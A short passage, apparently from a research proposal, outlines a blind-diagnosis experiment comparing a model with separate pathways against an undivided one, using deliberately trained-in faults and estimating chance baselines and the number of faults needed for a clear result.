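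A direct test would compare two models of the same size, trained on the same data, one with separate pathways and one without. Researchers could train the same faults into each, such as confusing kettles with toasters, reversing left and right, or attaching correct names to the wrong positions. It is essential to include the last fault because a divided model may be especially prone to it. People or programs would then try to diagnose each model with the same time and tools, without knowing which fault it had.

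Investigators would have to choose from the same list of faults for both models, because a random guess would be right 33% of the time when choosing among three parts but only about 4% of the time among 28 layers. The test would also need enough faults to give a clear result. If investigators diagnosed 80% of the faults correctly in the divided model and 70% in the undivided one, the test would need about 150 faults in each model for that difference to be twice its standard error.
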